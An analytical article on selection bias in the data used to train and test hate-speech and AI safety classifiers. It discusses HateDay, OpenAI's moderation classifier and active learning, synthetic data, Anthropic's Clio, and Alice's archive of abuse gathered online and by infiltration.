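HateDay's classifiers did worst in the non-European languages. Readers can check whether the rarity of hateful tweets explains this, because Tonneau and colleagues' 2026 study reports the number of hateful tweets and the best classifier's score for each sample. They left GPT-5.1, a general-purpose OpenAI model that they tested separately, out of the ranking that determined the best classifier.

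| Sample | Hateful tweets in 30,000 | Best average precision |
|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 31% |
| Spanish | 97 | 28% |
| Portuguese | 32 | 21% |
| German | 74 | 12% |
| English | 58 | 11% |
| Arabic | 76 | 8% |
| Indonesian | 37 | 8% |
| Turkish | 151 | 2% |
| India | 167 | 28% |
| Kenya | 59 | 10% |
| United States | 52 | 7% |
| Nigeria | 51 | 5% |

Each of the three non-European languages has a similar amount of hate to one of the European languages, so rarity can't explain the differences in their scores. Arabic scored 8% and German 12%, Indonesian 8% and Portuguese 21%, and Turkish 2% and French 31%. The comparison between Indonesian and Portuguese is shaky because it uses only 37 hateful tweets in Indonesian and 32 in Portuguese, but the one between Turkish and French uses more than 300.

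Classifiers performed worse in English than in French, Spanish and Portuguese, although researchers have published more hate speech datasets in English than in any other language. Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring tool, was the best classifier in 11 of the 12 samples. Its training data is not public, so nobody outside Google can check whether a shortage of Turkish examples explains its weakness in Turkish.

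### Matching targets and the amount of data

The HateDay team looked for what distinguished the samples with high scores from those with low ones. For each of the 12, they compared the mix of groups targeted in existing academic datasets with the mix they had found in the random tweets. The closer the match, the better the classifiers performed, with a correlation of $r = 0.76$. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 that there is no linear relationship.)

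HateDay also compares classifiers' scores with the amount of labelled data available. The correlation was −0.47, so samples with more data tended to have lower scores. The p-value was 0.127, meaning that if the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would appear about one time in eight. This evidence is too weak to conclude that extra data hurts, but it doesn't support the idea that volume by itself helps. The result fits the earlier arithmetic, in which collecting more data in the same way left the proportions unchanged.

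Twelve points are very few for such a conclusion. The standard formula gives 95% confidence intervals of about 0.33 to 0.93 for the first correlation and −0.82 to 0.14 for the second. These intervals are too narrow because they assume that the 12 samples are independent, but five are entirely or mostly in English, and the classifiers for those five share much of their training data.

Prevalence could also account for part of the result. Average precision tends to be higher where hate is more common, so if academic datasets match their targets best in those places, the match will look more useful than it is. In the table above, the number of hateful tweets and average precision correlate at 0.50. Removing Turkish, just one of the twelve points, raises the correlation to 0.77, about as high as the one for matching targets.

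Nigeria may be another such point. Average precision for Nigeria was 30.9% in HateDay, more than three times the overall mean, but 5% in the 2026 study, which used tweets from the same day and a narrower definition of hate. Anyone relying on the exact correlation with matching targets would first need to recalculate it with the new labels.

The Nigerian study is better evidence that the choice of training cases matters, because the team trained the same language model, XLM-T, on different datasets and tested each version on the random Nigerian tweets. The version trained on American posts scored 84% on held-out posts from that dataset but 0.6% on the random tweets. It wrongly flagged a Hausa phrase meaning "How are you", which contains a word spelled like an antisemitic slur. The version trained on a Nigerian dataset limited to hate against Fulani herdsmen scored 3.3% on the random tweets,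 partly because it missed other kinds of hate, such as misogyny. Training on 4,012 tweets that the team had collected to cover a wider range of Nigerian targets raised the score to 22.5%. The datasets also differed in their definitions and annotators, so the wider range of targets may not explain the whole improvement.

A further experiment compared two ways of collecting training data. Tonneau and colleagues had collected part of theirs with 89 hateful keywords and 45 names for communities that are often targeted. They collected the rest by active learning. In each of 25 rounds, they labelled 100 tweets that the current classifier had scored highly, then retrained it. When they cut both parts to the same size and the same share of hate, models trained on the active-learning part consistently did better on the random tweets.

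The reason appears to be variety. Only 7.5% of the hateful tweets in the keyword collection contained none of the search terms, compared with 72.5% in the active-learning collection and 94% in the random sample (about 46 of 49 hateful tweets). The keyword search would have missed nearly all the hate that an ordinary Nigerian user might come across. The 94% is uncertain because it is based on only 49 tweets, but even with a large error, the search would have missed most of the hate. Active learning reduced the bias but did not remove it, since it started from a classifier trained on the keyword tweets and could only find tweets that this classifier, or one of its successors, already scored highly.

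### How far the results reach

One of HateDay's samples contained only 31 hateful tweets. If the top-ranked one dropped from first place to tenth, behind nine harmless tweets, average precision would fall by about three points, which is large compared with the overall mean of 9.4%.

The labels are also uncertain. In the 2026 study, agreement between annotators was 0.50, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Tonneau and colleagues break down the votes for 423 tweets that ended up labelled hateful. All three annotators had chosen that label for 103 of them, and only one had for 169. The study's first author checked every tweet that any annotator had called hateful. When hate is this rare, changing the labels of a few dozen tweets can change a classifier's score a great deal.

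The choice of languages probably makes classifiers look better overall than they are. For the 2026 study, which used the same eight languages, the team considered only languages with at least one public hate speech dataset. Classifiers for languages without any public data would presumably do worse. The eight languages cover about 54% of the day's original tweets and exclude Japanese, which accounts for another 21%, as well as Korean, Farsi and Thai. The country samples are less representative than the language samples, because the researchers relied on profile locations and could identify a country for only about a quarter of users.

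All the tweets come from one platform and one day. An election or a riot can change which groups people attack within hours, and the vocabulary changes over the years. *Hatevolution* (2025) tested 20 language models on hate speech as it changes over time and found that the models' reliability looked different on fixed benchmarks than on time-sensitive ones. The Nigerian sample covers 2007 to 2023, so the low scores are not limited to one day in September, but that sample also comes from Twitter.

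Most of the classifiers date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-5.1 is newer, and Tonneau and colleagues gave it a written definition of hate speech but no labelled examples. Because it answered only yes or no, its average precision can't be calculated. It could find a large share of the hate only by wrongly flagging many more harmless tweets. This may be partly because its instructions included "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group, whereas the annotators were looking for direct attacks and incitement. OpenAI has released several stronger models since, and a current one using Twitter's rules might do much better.

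The older classifiers are still useful for deciding what people should review. In the 2026 study, about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of their ranking. Many of the tweets near the top that were not hateful contained profanity or insults, and others quoted hate speech to discuss it. On average, 38% of the tweets in the top 0.5% were offensive but not hateful. Classifiers trained on collections full of angry swearing would be likely to rank such tweets too high.

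Testing newer models on HateDay is harder because Tonneau and colleagues, like Waseem and Hovy, published only the tweets' ID numbers, in line with Twitter's terms. About 20% of the hateful tweets in the 2026 study had disappeared within five months. After the team adjusted for other differences between tweets, hateful ones were no more likely to disappear than neutral ones, contrary to what reviewers had observed about older datasets. The losses may therefore barely distort the balance between hateful and neutral tweets, but a sample with 31 hateful tweets is too small to lose six of them.

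## OpenAI's moderation classifier and sampling from user traffic

AI companies can draw random samples from their own users' traffic, but abuse is rare in those samples, which was also a problem for the HateDay team. OpenAI faced this problem when it built the classifier behind its Moderation API, a free service that other companies use to screen text. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; first released by OpenAI in 2022) explains in unusual detail how the company dealt with it.

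### How the classifier helped choose its own training data

In each round, OpenAI drew a large random sample of user traffic, masked personal information and ran the current classifier on every text to score it in eight categories, such as self-harm or threatening hate. It then made three selections in parallel. The first took texts at random, so that part of the data kept the proportions of real traffic. The second picked at random among texts that scored above a threshold in some category. The third took the texts with scores closest to 0.5, where the classifier was most uncertain. OpenAI pooled the selections, adjusted the mix, had people label the texts and retrained the classifier. The retrained classifier's scores then guided selection in the next round.

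To make the selected texts more varied, Markov and colleagues weighted them by the square root of the number of texts that shared certain metadata. If one group has 9,500 texts and another has 500, the square roots are about 97 and 22, so the smaller group's share rises from 5% to about 19%. The researchers don't name the metadata, so outsiders can't tell whether it included language. The weights only affect texts that one of the three selections has already picked.

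To measure the benefit, the team ran the procedure twice, starting from the same 6,000 labelled public examples, once with active learning and once with purely random selection. In each of three rounds, the classifier scored 500,000 texts from traffic and the team added about 2,000 of them to the training data.

| Label | Share of random selection | Share of active selection |
|---|---|---|
| Any undesired content | 3.4% | about 40% |
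| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% |

After three rounds, the classifier trained on the actively selected texts also did better in every category.

### The feedback problem

At a prevalence of 0.03%, the 500,000 texts in a round contain about 150 cases of threatening hate. A random selection of 2,000 texts would include 0.6 of them on average, while active learning found about 13. The average inclusion probability therefore rose from 0.4% to about 9%, but it did not rise equally for all 150. If $f(x)$ is the classifier's current score for a text $x$, the chance that the text gets a label is roughly

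$$s(x) = s_{\text{random}} + s_{\text{high}}(f(x)) + s_{\text{uncertain}}(f(x))$$

A threat in a language the classifier barely handles, or one that uses an unfamiliar code word, may score close to zero. Because that score is neither above the threshold nor near 0.5, the last two terms are zero and only the random part can select it. Even if all 2,000 places had gone to the random part, its chance would have been 0.4%. The threats that the classifier already recognised must have had a chance above the 9% average, so they were at least 22 times as likely to enter the training data as the low-scoring threat. Retraining on them makes the classifier better at finding similar threats.

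Suppose, generously, that the random part contains 2,000 texts, that 5% of traffic is not in English, and that threatening hate is equally common in all languages. The random part then includes 100 non-English texts and, on average, 0.03 cases of threatening hate among them, which is one case every 33 rounds for all non-English languages combined. Threats are much easier to find in a language in which the classifier already has some ability, perhaps because that language resembles English, since the score-based selections will then start to find them too.

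An ordinary test may not reveal the gap. OpenAI measured progress on about 5,500 texts from its traffic. The researchers don't say whether they drew these texts at random, but if they did, the set would contain one or two cases of threatening hate, almost certainly in English.

*D-CALM* (2023) describes how a classifier can become "confidently wrong" about some texts, and how labelling only the texts it is unsure about may never correct it. Silcock and Löwe (2026) measured how severe this problem can be in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*. They trained a classifier to find hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.34% of a collection of social media comments. All 50 hateful examples in the classifier's initial training set attacked Muslims. In each round, a selection method chose 100 more comments to label.

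When the method chose comments with scores closest to 0.5, the final classifier found only 2% of the test comments that attacked other religions, fewer than with random selection. It found 55% with discriminative active learning, which trains a second model to tell labelled comments from unlabelled ones, then chooses the comments that least resemble those already labelled. Neither classifier was a usable filter, since more than four in five flags were wrong under every method. The problem also depends on the task. When Silcock and Löwe repeated the experiment on news articles, starting with world news and leaving out sport, almost every method recovered the sports articles.

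OpenAI's pipeline used the same 0.5 rule to select uncertain texts, but it combined the rule with two other selections and started from a much wider set of examples, so the 2% can't be used to estimate its performance. Markov and colleagues say they did not try methods that select for variety because of the computation required. Active learning worked well in the Nigerian study, probably because the keyword search behind its starting data was broad enough for the first classifier to learn something about many kinds of hate.

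### The gaps OpenAI disclosed

Only about 5% of the classifier's training samples were not in English, and OpenAI had not rigorously tested it on other languages. Most of the company's traffic was in English at the time, so 5% may have been roughly representative, but a representative share can still be far too small for a classifier to learn to recognise threats in a language such as Telugu. Much of the data also came from a US context, and the team designed its categories to fit that data. For example, the category for sexual content about illegal acts followed US law most closely.

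Earlier versions of the classifier scored the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. They could also label "all immigrants." as hate. For the second phrase, the team found a likely cause in the training data, where 17 of the 21 examples containing it were undesired. They came from a published set of functional tests, which included a misspelled death threat against all immigrants. The labels were correct, but four harmless examples were too few to teach the classifier that the phrase itself is harmless. The "football" shortcut in the tweet classifiers is the same fault, but it came from a keyword search, whereas this one came from sentences people had written as tests.

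To look for more such shortcuts, the team took training examples and deleted words until the classifier's score dropped below 0.8. On average this cut a text from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the remaining fragments were unsafe on their own, and the researchers reviewed the others by hand. In separate testing before release, staff found that the "#" sign raised hate scores, because many of the hateful training examples were short tweets. The deletion check is useful for over-refusal, but it only examines phrases in the training data, so it cannot detect which kinds of abuse are missing.

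### Synthetic examples and real traffic

OpenAI began its repair with sentence templates that tended to produce false alarms, such as "[subject] is selfish". The template gave a hateful example when the subject was an identity group and a harmless one when it was an object, such as "black blanket". A classifier trained on both can't rely on the word "black" or the insult alone. The team added 69,000 synthetic examples to about 90,000 public ones, then added 60,000 labelled texts from real traffic. It tested each version of the classifier on traffic and scored it from 0 to 1, using a measure nearly the same as average precision.

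| Category | Public data | With synthetic examples | With real traffic as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Threatening hate | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

Real traffic improved the classifier more than the synthetic examples did in seven of the eight categories, all but sexual content about minors. The comparison favours traffic somewhat, because the test texts also came from traffic and the templates were aimed mainly at hate. Markov and colleagues didn't test traffic without the synthetic examples, so the table can't show whether the templates were still useful once enough real data was available. The classifier got worse when the team generated twice as many synthetic examples as it had labelled ones and assumed that each matched the label requested in its prompt.

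The team also used unlabelled traffic. It trained the classifier so that its internal representations of public texts and traffic became hard to tell apart, which should help what it learned from one apply to the other. When the only labelled data was public, this raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281. Once labelled traffic was available, it raised the score only from 0.621 to 0.632.

The templates reduced the bias but did not remove it. Markov and colleagues reported that the word "gay" could still raise hate scores. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an outside audit of commercial moderation services, found that they often relied on identity terms such as "black". OpenAI's service did slightly better than most, but all of them missed hate speech that did not contain such terms. They also wrongly flagged replies to hate speech and slurs reclaimed by the groups they target.

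### OpenAI's later models

In September 2024, OpenAI replaced the classifier with one based on GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), scores on an internal test rose by 42% overall and improved in 98% of 40 languages. The largest gains were in Telugu (6.4 times the old score), Bengali (5.6 times) and Marathi (4.6 times). Since the maximum score on this measure is 1, the old model's score in Telugu can't have been above 0.16. OpenAI did not say how it collected the test texts. The gains can't be credited to better data alone, because GPT-4o was a much stronger model to start from.

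That model was still in service in June 2026. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the same training ingredients as in 2022, namely real-world data, active learning, expert labels and synthetic examples, but doesn't break the data down by language or source. It lists caste among the grounds for hate, so the categories are not confined to American concerns. OpenAI still hasn't disclosed how much of the data is sampled at random, which is the part needed to capture unfamiliar abuse.

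In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that take a written policy and a text as input and reason about whether the text breaks the policy. This design needs fewer examples than a conventional classifier. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a conventional classifier never receives the policy and has to infer it from labelled examples. If the examples of hate all concern three groups, the classifier may in effect learn a rule about those three groups. A model that is given the policy can apply it to a fourth group, provided that it can interpret the language and the insult.

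However, such models are slow and expensive to run. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small classifiers to decide which content goes to Safety Reasoner, its in-house policy-reading model. Anything the small classifiers miss never reaches it. If they catch 95% of the abuse in one language and 60% in another, and the larger model correctly judges 90% of what it receives, the whole system catches about 86% of the abuse in the first language and 54% in the second. Anthropic has adopted a similar arrangement, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). The first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that works on the chatbot's internal activity, and the second is a combination of classifiers that needs more computing power.

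OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on the open models does not show how well they classify content in different languages. Its multilingual test used general-knowledge questions, which the company notes do not directly measure this. On those questions, the larger model scored 85% in Spanish and 60% in Yoruba at its highest reasoning setting. The report also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can outperform a model that reads the policy, so developers still have a reason to collect abuse data.

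### Whether synthetic data removes the bias

Anthropic relied much more heavily on generated text for the classifiers described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The team wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining the properties of household chemicals but forbids explaining how to acquire restricted ones. A model without refusal training then wrote requests and answers for each kind. The team translated and paraphrased these, added known jailbreak techniques, and had a model invent further attacks from descriptions of existing ones. The extra harmless texts came from contractors, not users.

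This is a sensible choice for chemical weapons because serious attempts are so rare. It also lets the classifier learn about an attack before any attacker has been caught. But the list of rules, the model that writes the examples and the model that checks them can each leave something out.

The writing model may refuse. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, gave the same 155,380 prompts to eight models to produce training data for hate speech classifiers. Half the prompts asked for a fictional character's negative views of an identity group and half for positive ones. Claude 3 Haiku produced a usable text for 12.3% of them and Llama 3.1 8B for 99.2%. Llama's texts were also hateful more often, so it supplied about 26% of the hateful examples and Claude less than 1%. A developer who used only a cautious model would get mostly the hate that this model doesn't recognise as a reason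 to refuse. Adding more models helped: with the size of the training set held constant, classifiers trained on the output of all eight did better than those trained on the output of one. (The paper's text and its table disagree about how much better.)

Gaps in older classifiers can also carry over into datasets built with them. Zhang and colleagues based many of their fictional characters on posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum, but used only posts longer than 500 characters that Google's Perspective had scored above 0.7 for attacks on identity. Six existing models then classified each generated text, which was labelled hateful only if at least four of them classified it that way. Hateful posts that Perspective missed were therefore unlikely to be the basis for a character, and any generated hate that most of the six models missed was labelled harmless.

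Disabling a model's refusals does not make its toxic text as varied as people's. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, had models with their refusals disabled rewrite neutral sentences as toxic ones. The human data contained 390 different insults, and each model used between 293 and 386. The models differed more from people in how often they repeated a word. One used a single swear word more than 15,000 times, while the most common one in the human data appeared about 6,000 times. Models trained on the generated text were worse at rewriting toxic sentences politely. Detecting abuse is a different task, but a narrow range of insults would hurt a detector too.

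Model-generated prompts also tend to be more grammatical and explicit than real ones, according to *HaloGuard 1.0*. Its generated prompts therefore imitate the style of real prompts, many of which come from existing safety datasets, and this reintroduces some of the selection bias in those datasets.

Translation is an obvious remedy for missing languages, and about 62% of HaloGuard's training and evaluation records are in languages other than English. HaloGuard includes both harmful and harmless examples in all 46 languages, because a classifier that sees only harmful examples in translation may learn to treat the language itself as a sign of harm. *CultureGuard* (2025) also adapted English safety data to other cultures before translating it by machine. It then translated the data back and compared the safety labels that an English classifier gave to both English versions. This check catches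 translations that lose the harmful meaning, but because the process starts with English examples, it misses slurs and scams that have no English counterpart.

Still, generated data may cover abuse that collectors have missed. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) notes that a model's broad knowledge can correct some biases even as its lack of variety reinforces others. Zhang and colleagues tested this on newer subjects of hate, such as the war in Ukraine and mask-wearing during the pandemic. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 540 generated examples raised its F1 score from 61.0 to 76.7. This quick improvement was possible because the researchers already knew which subjects were missing. OpenAI's moderation model scored 48.7 overall and 12.4 on hate about masks, partly because OpenAI classes attacks on groups without a protected trait as harassment, not hate.

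### Searching traffic without the classifier's scores

To find a gap that nobody has thought of, a company has to examine its traffic without relying on its classifiers. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool Anthropic built that can do this. A model summarises each conversation in a sample, the system groups similar summaries into clusters, and a model writes a title for each cluster. Staff can therefore study patterns of use without reading the conversations, although a few authorised employees can trace suspicious clusters back to accounts. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

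To check Anthropic's safety classifiers, researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5 by how concerning they were. They then compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two usually agreed ($r = 0.71$), but the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged conversations about job applications, probably because CVs are full of personal details, and about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

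Active learning based on the classifiers' scores could easily have missed the translations, whereas Clio grouped them by subject regardless of score. But Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's ratings as the truth. Some of Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude, so a classifier's score and Claude's rating may both be too low for the same conversation, in which case comparing them shows no discrepancy. The published results also leave out business customers. Anthropic runs Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations, but not on traffic from certain organisations whose contracts rule out keeping their data.

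Clustering still cannot find rare abuse, because a cluster needs many similar conversations. If threatening hate were as rare on Claude as in OpenAI's random sample, 100,000 conversations would contain about 30 cases. With 5% of traffic in languages other than English, one or two of those would be in another language, far too few to form a cluster of their own.

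## Alice's Rabbit Hole archive and data gathered by infiltration

An AI company's traffic contains only what people type into its products. Criminals and extremists also recruit, plan and swap methods on forums and in chat groups, and a small industry records what they do there. One such firm, Alice, uses its records to test AI models and build training data for their developers.

### From tracking extremists to testing chatbots

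Alice began in 2018 as ActiveFence and kept that name until 2026. Its first customers were consumer platforms. According to SiliconANGLE's *Alice raises $140M as its AI security business grows more than 500%* (2026), Alice's analysts tracked fraud rings, extremist networks and coordinated manipulation, and stored everything they logged in an archive called Rabbit Hole. Alice now uses attacks from the archive to test AI models for customers including Anthropic, Google and Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models for businesses.

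Alice describes its collection methods only in general terms. Bar (2026), in *Why We Became Alice*, writes that the company spent years "crawling and interpreting" the most dangerous parts of the web. Crawling means using a program to visit and copy pages automatically. An executive quoted by Technology Times said that ActiveFence collected from the open web, from pages that search engines don't index, and from the dark web, where users are anonymous. Alice's *Youth Safety in AI Program* mentions real-time data from what minors say online but doesn't explain how the company gets it. None of these descriptions mentions assumed identities, so Rabbit Hole may contain no infiltration data.

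Chatbots only came into wide use in late 2022, so most of what the analysts logged before then must have been written by people for other people. To test a model with such a record, someone has to turn it into a prompt. For instance, a message from a fake employer might become a request to write one. That person chooses which records to convert and guesses how a fraudster would phrase the request, and both decisions can introduce selection bias. Customers may also receive a mixture, since Alice's *Foundation Models, Fortified for Endurance* offers training datasets that people wrote, that models generated or that the company collected online. A prompt from Alice may therefore not be a real attack, even though the company has a large archive of them.

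### What the published figures leave open

Alice claims that Rabbit Hole is the largest dataset of its kind. According to Alice's *AI Security Reference*, it contains billions of real-world examples in more than 120 languages, and the company's customers include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and NVIDIA. The company also says it works with eight of the ten leading AI labs and employs more than 150 researchers (Ynetnews, *Israeli-founded Alice raises $140M to stop AI from going rogue*, 2026).

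Alice does not publish counts by language, targeted group or tactic, so its totals are compatible with very different archives. If it held one billion examples spread evenly over 120 languages, each language would have about 8.3 million. If 99% were in English, the other 119 languages would average about 84,000 each, and some could have a few dozen.

The number of languages also depends on the product. In *AI Without Borders*, a post on the company's website, Berger (2025) claimed support for more than 117 languages but offered adversarial testing and live filtering in "20+". On its reference page, the company now advertises testing in more than 120 languages but still lists "20+" for the live filter. The archive can therefore include languages that the filter does not cover.

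Berger also mentions more than 300 native experts. That is far more than most academic teams could afford, but fewer than three per language. Alice says it covers more than 20 areas of abuse, which makes at least 2,340 combinations of language and abuse area. If each expert handled one combination, 300 experts would cover about 13% of the total. In practice people handle several, and software helps, but a small language is unlikely to have its own specialists in fraud, terrorism and child abuse. On its page for model developers, Alice claims native speakers in "dozens of languages" and support for over 100, which suggests that some languages have no native speaker on the team.

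Outsiders can't get the missing detail from Alice's tests either. Dina (2026) reports in *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship* that Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, declined to tell Bloomberg which models the company tests, citing confidentiality.

Some of the company's smaller datasets are more open. Alice and Inflection AI, a chatbot developer, announced an open set of red-teaming conversations about risks that build up over many messages, such as emotional dependency and misplaced belief. The summary in Alice's *Your AI project is ready. Is your security posture?* says that further training on this data "improved safety measurably" in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super model. It doesn't say by how much, or give the dataset's size, languages or mix of topics. The dataset wouldn't reveal much about Rabbit Hole in any case, because testers produce red-teaming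 conversations, and analysts tracking extremists in 2018 wouldn't have found emotional dependency on chatbots.

Another release is closer to the archive. Alice contributed seven open evaluation datasets to Model Risk Bench, a collection of safety tests from NVIDIA and partners. Alice says it built the datasets from real-world adversarial examples. Researchers can count the languages and tactics in them, but couldn't treat the counts as a description of Rabbit Hole, because Alice chose what to release and presumably picked examples that suited the tests.

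### Cohere's training and test data

Cohere's models support more than 100 languages. Its head of AI safety, Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant, was worried about abuse in languages that conventional detection systems don't cover, especially non-Romance languages. According to Alice's *Strengthening Model Safety with Advanced, Multilingual Red Teaming* (2026), the company sells Cohere feeds of annotated risky prompts, which Cohere uses to train its models. Alice's staff also attack specific Cohere features and new releases to find weaknesses.

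Goldfarb-Tarrant reports that Cohere reduced its "time to mitigation" by 38% within three months. This measures how quickly a team deals with problems, and a team can get much faster at fixing the problems it knows about while remaining unaware of others. The case study is also marketing material, and it gives no results by language, although languages were the original concern. Alice makes a similar claim about Amazon's Nova models in *How Alice Helps Amazon Build Safer Models* (Berger, 2025), which says that automated and manual attacks cut testing from weeks to hours.

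Alice supplies Cohere with test prompts as well as training prompts, so the tests can also miss abuse that is absent from its archive. Goldfarb-Tarrant calls Alice one of the company's main sources of data for safety evaluation. Suppose that 20% of the abuse in some language uses tactics missing from the archive, and that after training, the model refuses 95% of requests that use the familiar tactics and 50% of those that use the missing ones. Its true refusal rate is $0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 86\%$, but a test drawn from the archive would put it at 95%. The early tweet classifiers got good scores for treating "football" as a sign of sexism in the same way. Cohere's other sources of test data may expose some of the gap, but the case study doesn't say what they are or whether they cover the same languages.

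### What invented tests miss

Developers still have good reasons to pay for records of real abuse. Berger gives the example of the Spanish word *levantado*, literally "lifted" or "picked up". In Mexico it often means kidnapped by a criminal group, and when used about Mexican migrants in the United States, it can mean detained by immigration officers. A tester who translated an English prompt about kidnapping would probably use the standard word, *secuestrado*, and never find out whether the model understood *levantado*. Someone who had read real messages about abductions would know to try it.

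Data from outside a company's products can also cover people missing from its own data, such as a fraudster who opts out of data sharing but discusses the fraud on a forum. If an analyst records that discussion, the developer can train its model on the method before anyone tries it on the chatbot. Alice lists this kind of head start among the benefits for Cohere.

Conversations among criminals can also reveal how a scheme works from start to finish, including steps that a tester inventing prompts would have to guess. Gadi Aviran, who ran the Israeli intelligence firm SenseCy, said in an interview with Keren in *Cyber Intelligence From the Deep Web* that a crawler can find a stolen card number but can't establish why criminals picked a particular victim or what steps they plan to take.

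OpenAI's moderation classifier also improved more with real traffic than with synthetic examples, but forum posts are less like chatbot requests than that traffic is, so they could help less. To measure the benefit, a developer would have to train the same model with and without Alice's data and test both versions on attacks from another source. Neither the Cohere case study nor Alice's product pages contain such a comparison.

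### How undercover collection works

Crawlers can't copy discussions they can't reach, so some firms have people infiltrate them. Aviran founded one of these firms, Terrogence, in 2004, and SenseCy grew out of it. He said Terrogence began by asking clients what they wanted to know, whereas most companies in the field collected everything they could and searched it afterwards. Terrogence staff then created fictional people, each with an invented life story, and used them to enter closed parts of the web. He said they never used a real person's identity.

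Aviran said the only way to belong in the most exclusive places was to take part in the discussions. His staff did so, though they never shared information about customers, and they sometimes bought stolen information or malware to analyse. Their records therefore include conversations that the investigators helped to shape.

Evan Kohlmann, who co-founded the security firm Flashpoint, spent two decades watching terrorist groups online. He told TechRadar's *The deep web* that he used the same tools as everyone else on a forum. If members connected through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, he did too. He said investigators get banned if their technique stands out, and lose their accounts if they ask too many questions that a real member wouldn't. This limits what an undercover record can contain. A researcher building a dataset might want to ask a fraudster for every version of a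 script, or for the versions that failed, but those questions would arouse suspicion.

Members may also know that someone is watching. In 2005 a leading figure on an al-Qaeda forum, who knew that Kohlmann was reading it anonymously, posted a clip of Kohlmann's BBC interview as a veiled threat. People who suspect surveillance can move their serious conversations elsewhere, so the remaining messages may be the ones they don't mind others seeing.

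### Where infiltration selects

These accounts describe the method, but its effect on the data mostly has to be inferred, because the practitioners give no figures for what they miss.

Clients influence the selection before any analyst logs in. Aviran's customers included governments and companies in finance, health and insurance, and he said they wanted to know about dangers to themselves, not about the dangers of the web in general. A group that steals from banks is therefore likely to attract more attention than one that sells fake loans to market traders, unless the fake loans also cost a bank or a platform money. Rabbit Hole probably also over-represents the problems of the platforms that paid for the original research, although Alice may since have collected more widely for its AI customers.

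Language and local knowledge limit which groups an analyst can enter. Software can translate a forum well enough for an analyst to follow it, but a member who chats in stilted or dated slang will soon stand out. Live chat makes it harder to blend in because others expect an answer within minutes. Groups in languages with few analysts are likely to be missing from infiltration data, even when crawlers can collect public posts in those languages.

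Groups also differ in how willing they are to let strangers in. An extremist movement that wants recruits has to be easy to find. Kohlmann described militants in Iraq who announced attacks in advance on the messaging service Telegram to impress their peers. A fraud ring of five old friends doesn't need to be found, and some criminal markets admit newcomers only with an invitation code. State operations can be even harder to observe. Aviran said his firm saw very little of them, except in countries such as Iran, where state and private activity often mix. An archive built by infiltration would therefore contain much more material from groups that seek an audience than from groups that avoid one.

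Short-lived groups are easy to miss too. Sanchez Martine (2026), in *Active dark web monitoring with Google Threat Intelligence and Agentic TI*, says that police seizures and the quick appearance of new forums make continuous monitoring difficult. If analysts need three months to find a forum and gain access, and can't read older posts, they see nothing of a forum that closes after two months, a quarter of the life of one that lasts four months, and seven eighths of one that lasts two years. The loss is much smaller if new members can read old posts. It isn't clear which way this biases the data, because a forum may close quickly because its members are careful, or because they are careless and the police catch them.

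Even inside a group, nobody can read everything. Kohlmann's small team could once record nearly every exchange on the terrorist forums it watched, but he said this had become impossible and that analysts now need an initial lead. Researchers at the security firm Sophos take part in dark-web forums, and its *Using AI to identify cybercrime masterminds* acknowledges that reading the posts is slow and that the researchers may miss things. Following leads creates the same feedback problem as active learning, since a lead usually comes from a person, phrase or method that somebody already recognises. Language models should make it much easier to read everything, which would reduce this part of the bias but would not help with groups that nobody has entered.

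Small differences at each stage add up quickly because the probabilities multiply. For an abusive message in group $g$, the inclusion probability can be written as

$$s_g = w_g \, e_g \, v_g \, r_g$$

where $w_g$ is the chance that someone pays to watch the group, $e_g$ the chance that an analyst then gets in, $v_g$ the chance that the message is still available or appears while the analyst is there, and $r_g$ the chance that the analyst notices and records it. Each is the chance of passing that stage for messages that have passed the earlier ones. If one group is half as likely as another to pass each of the four stages, its messages are one sixteenth as likely to reach the archive. Two groups that produced equal amounts of abuse would then make up 94% and 6% of the records. No single stage would look badly unfair, and an auditor who checked only the languages the analysts speak would find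 a ratio of two to one.

### The terrorist content database run by GIFCT

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. Its members share a database of hashes, which are short codes computed from files that work like fingerprints, and the rule for what the database includes is public. When a member company finds terrorist material on its service, it can add the hash to the database. Other members can then check uploads for matches and apply their own rules to whatever they find. The database contains the hashes and some labels but not the images or videos, so nobody could train a chatbot on it directly. It is still an example of how a reasonable-looking rule can determine what a collection contains.

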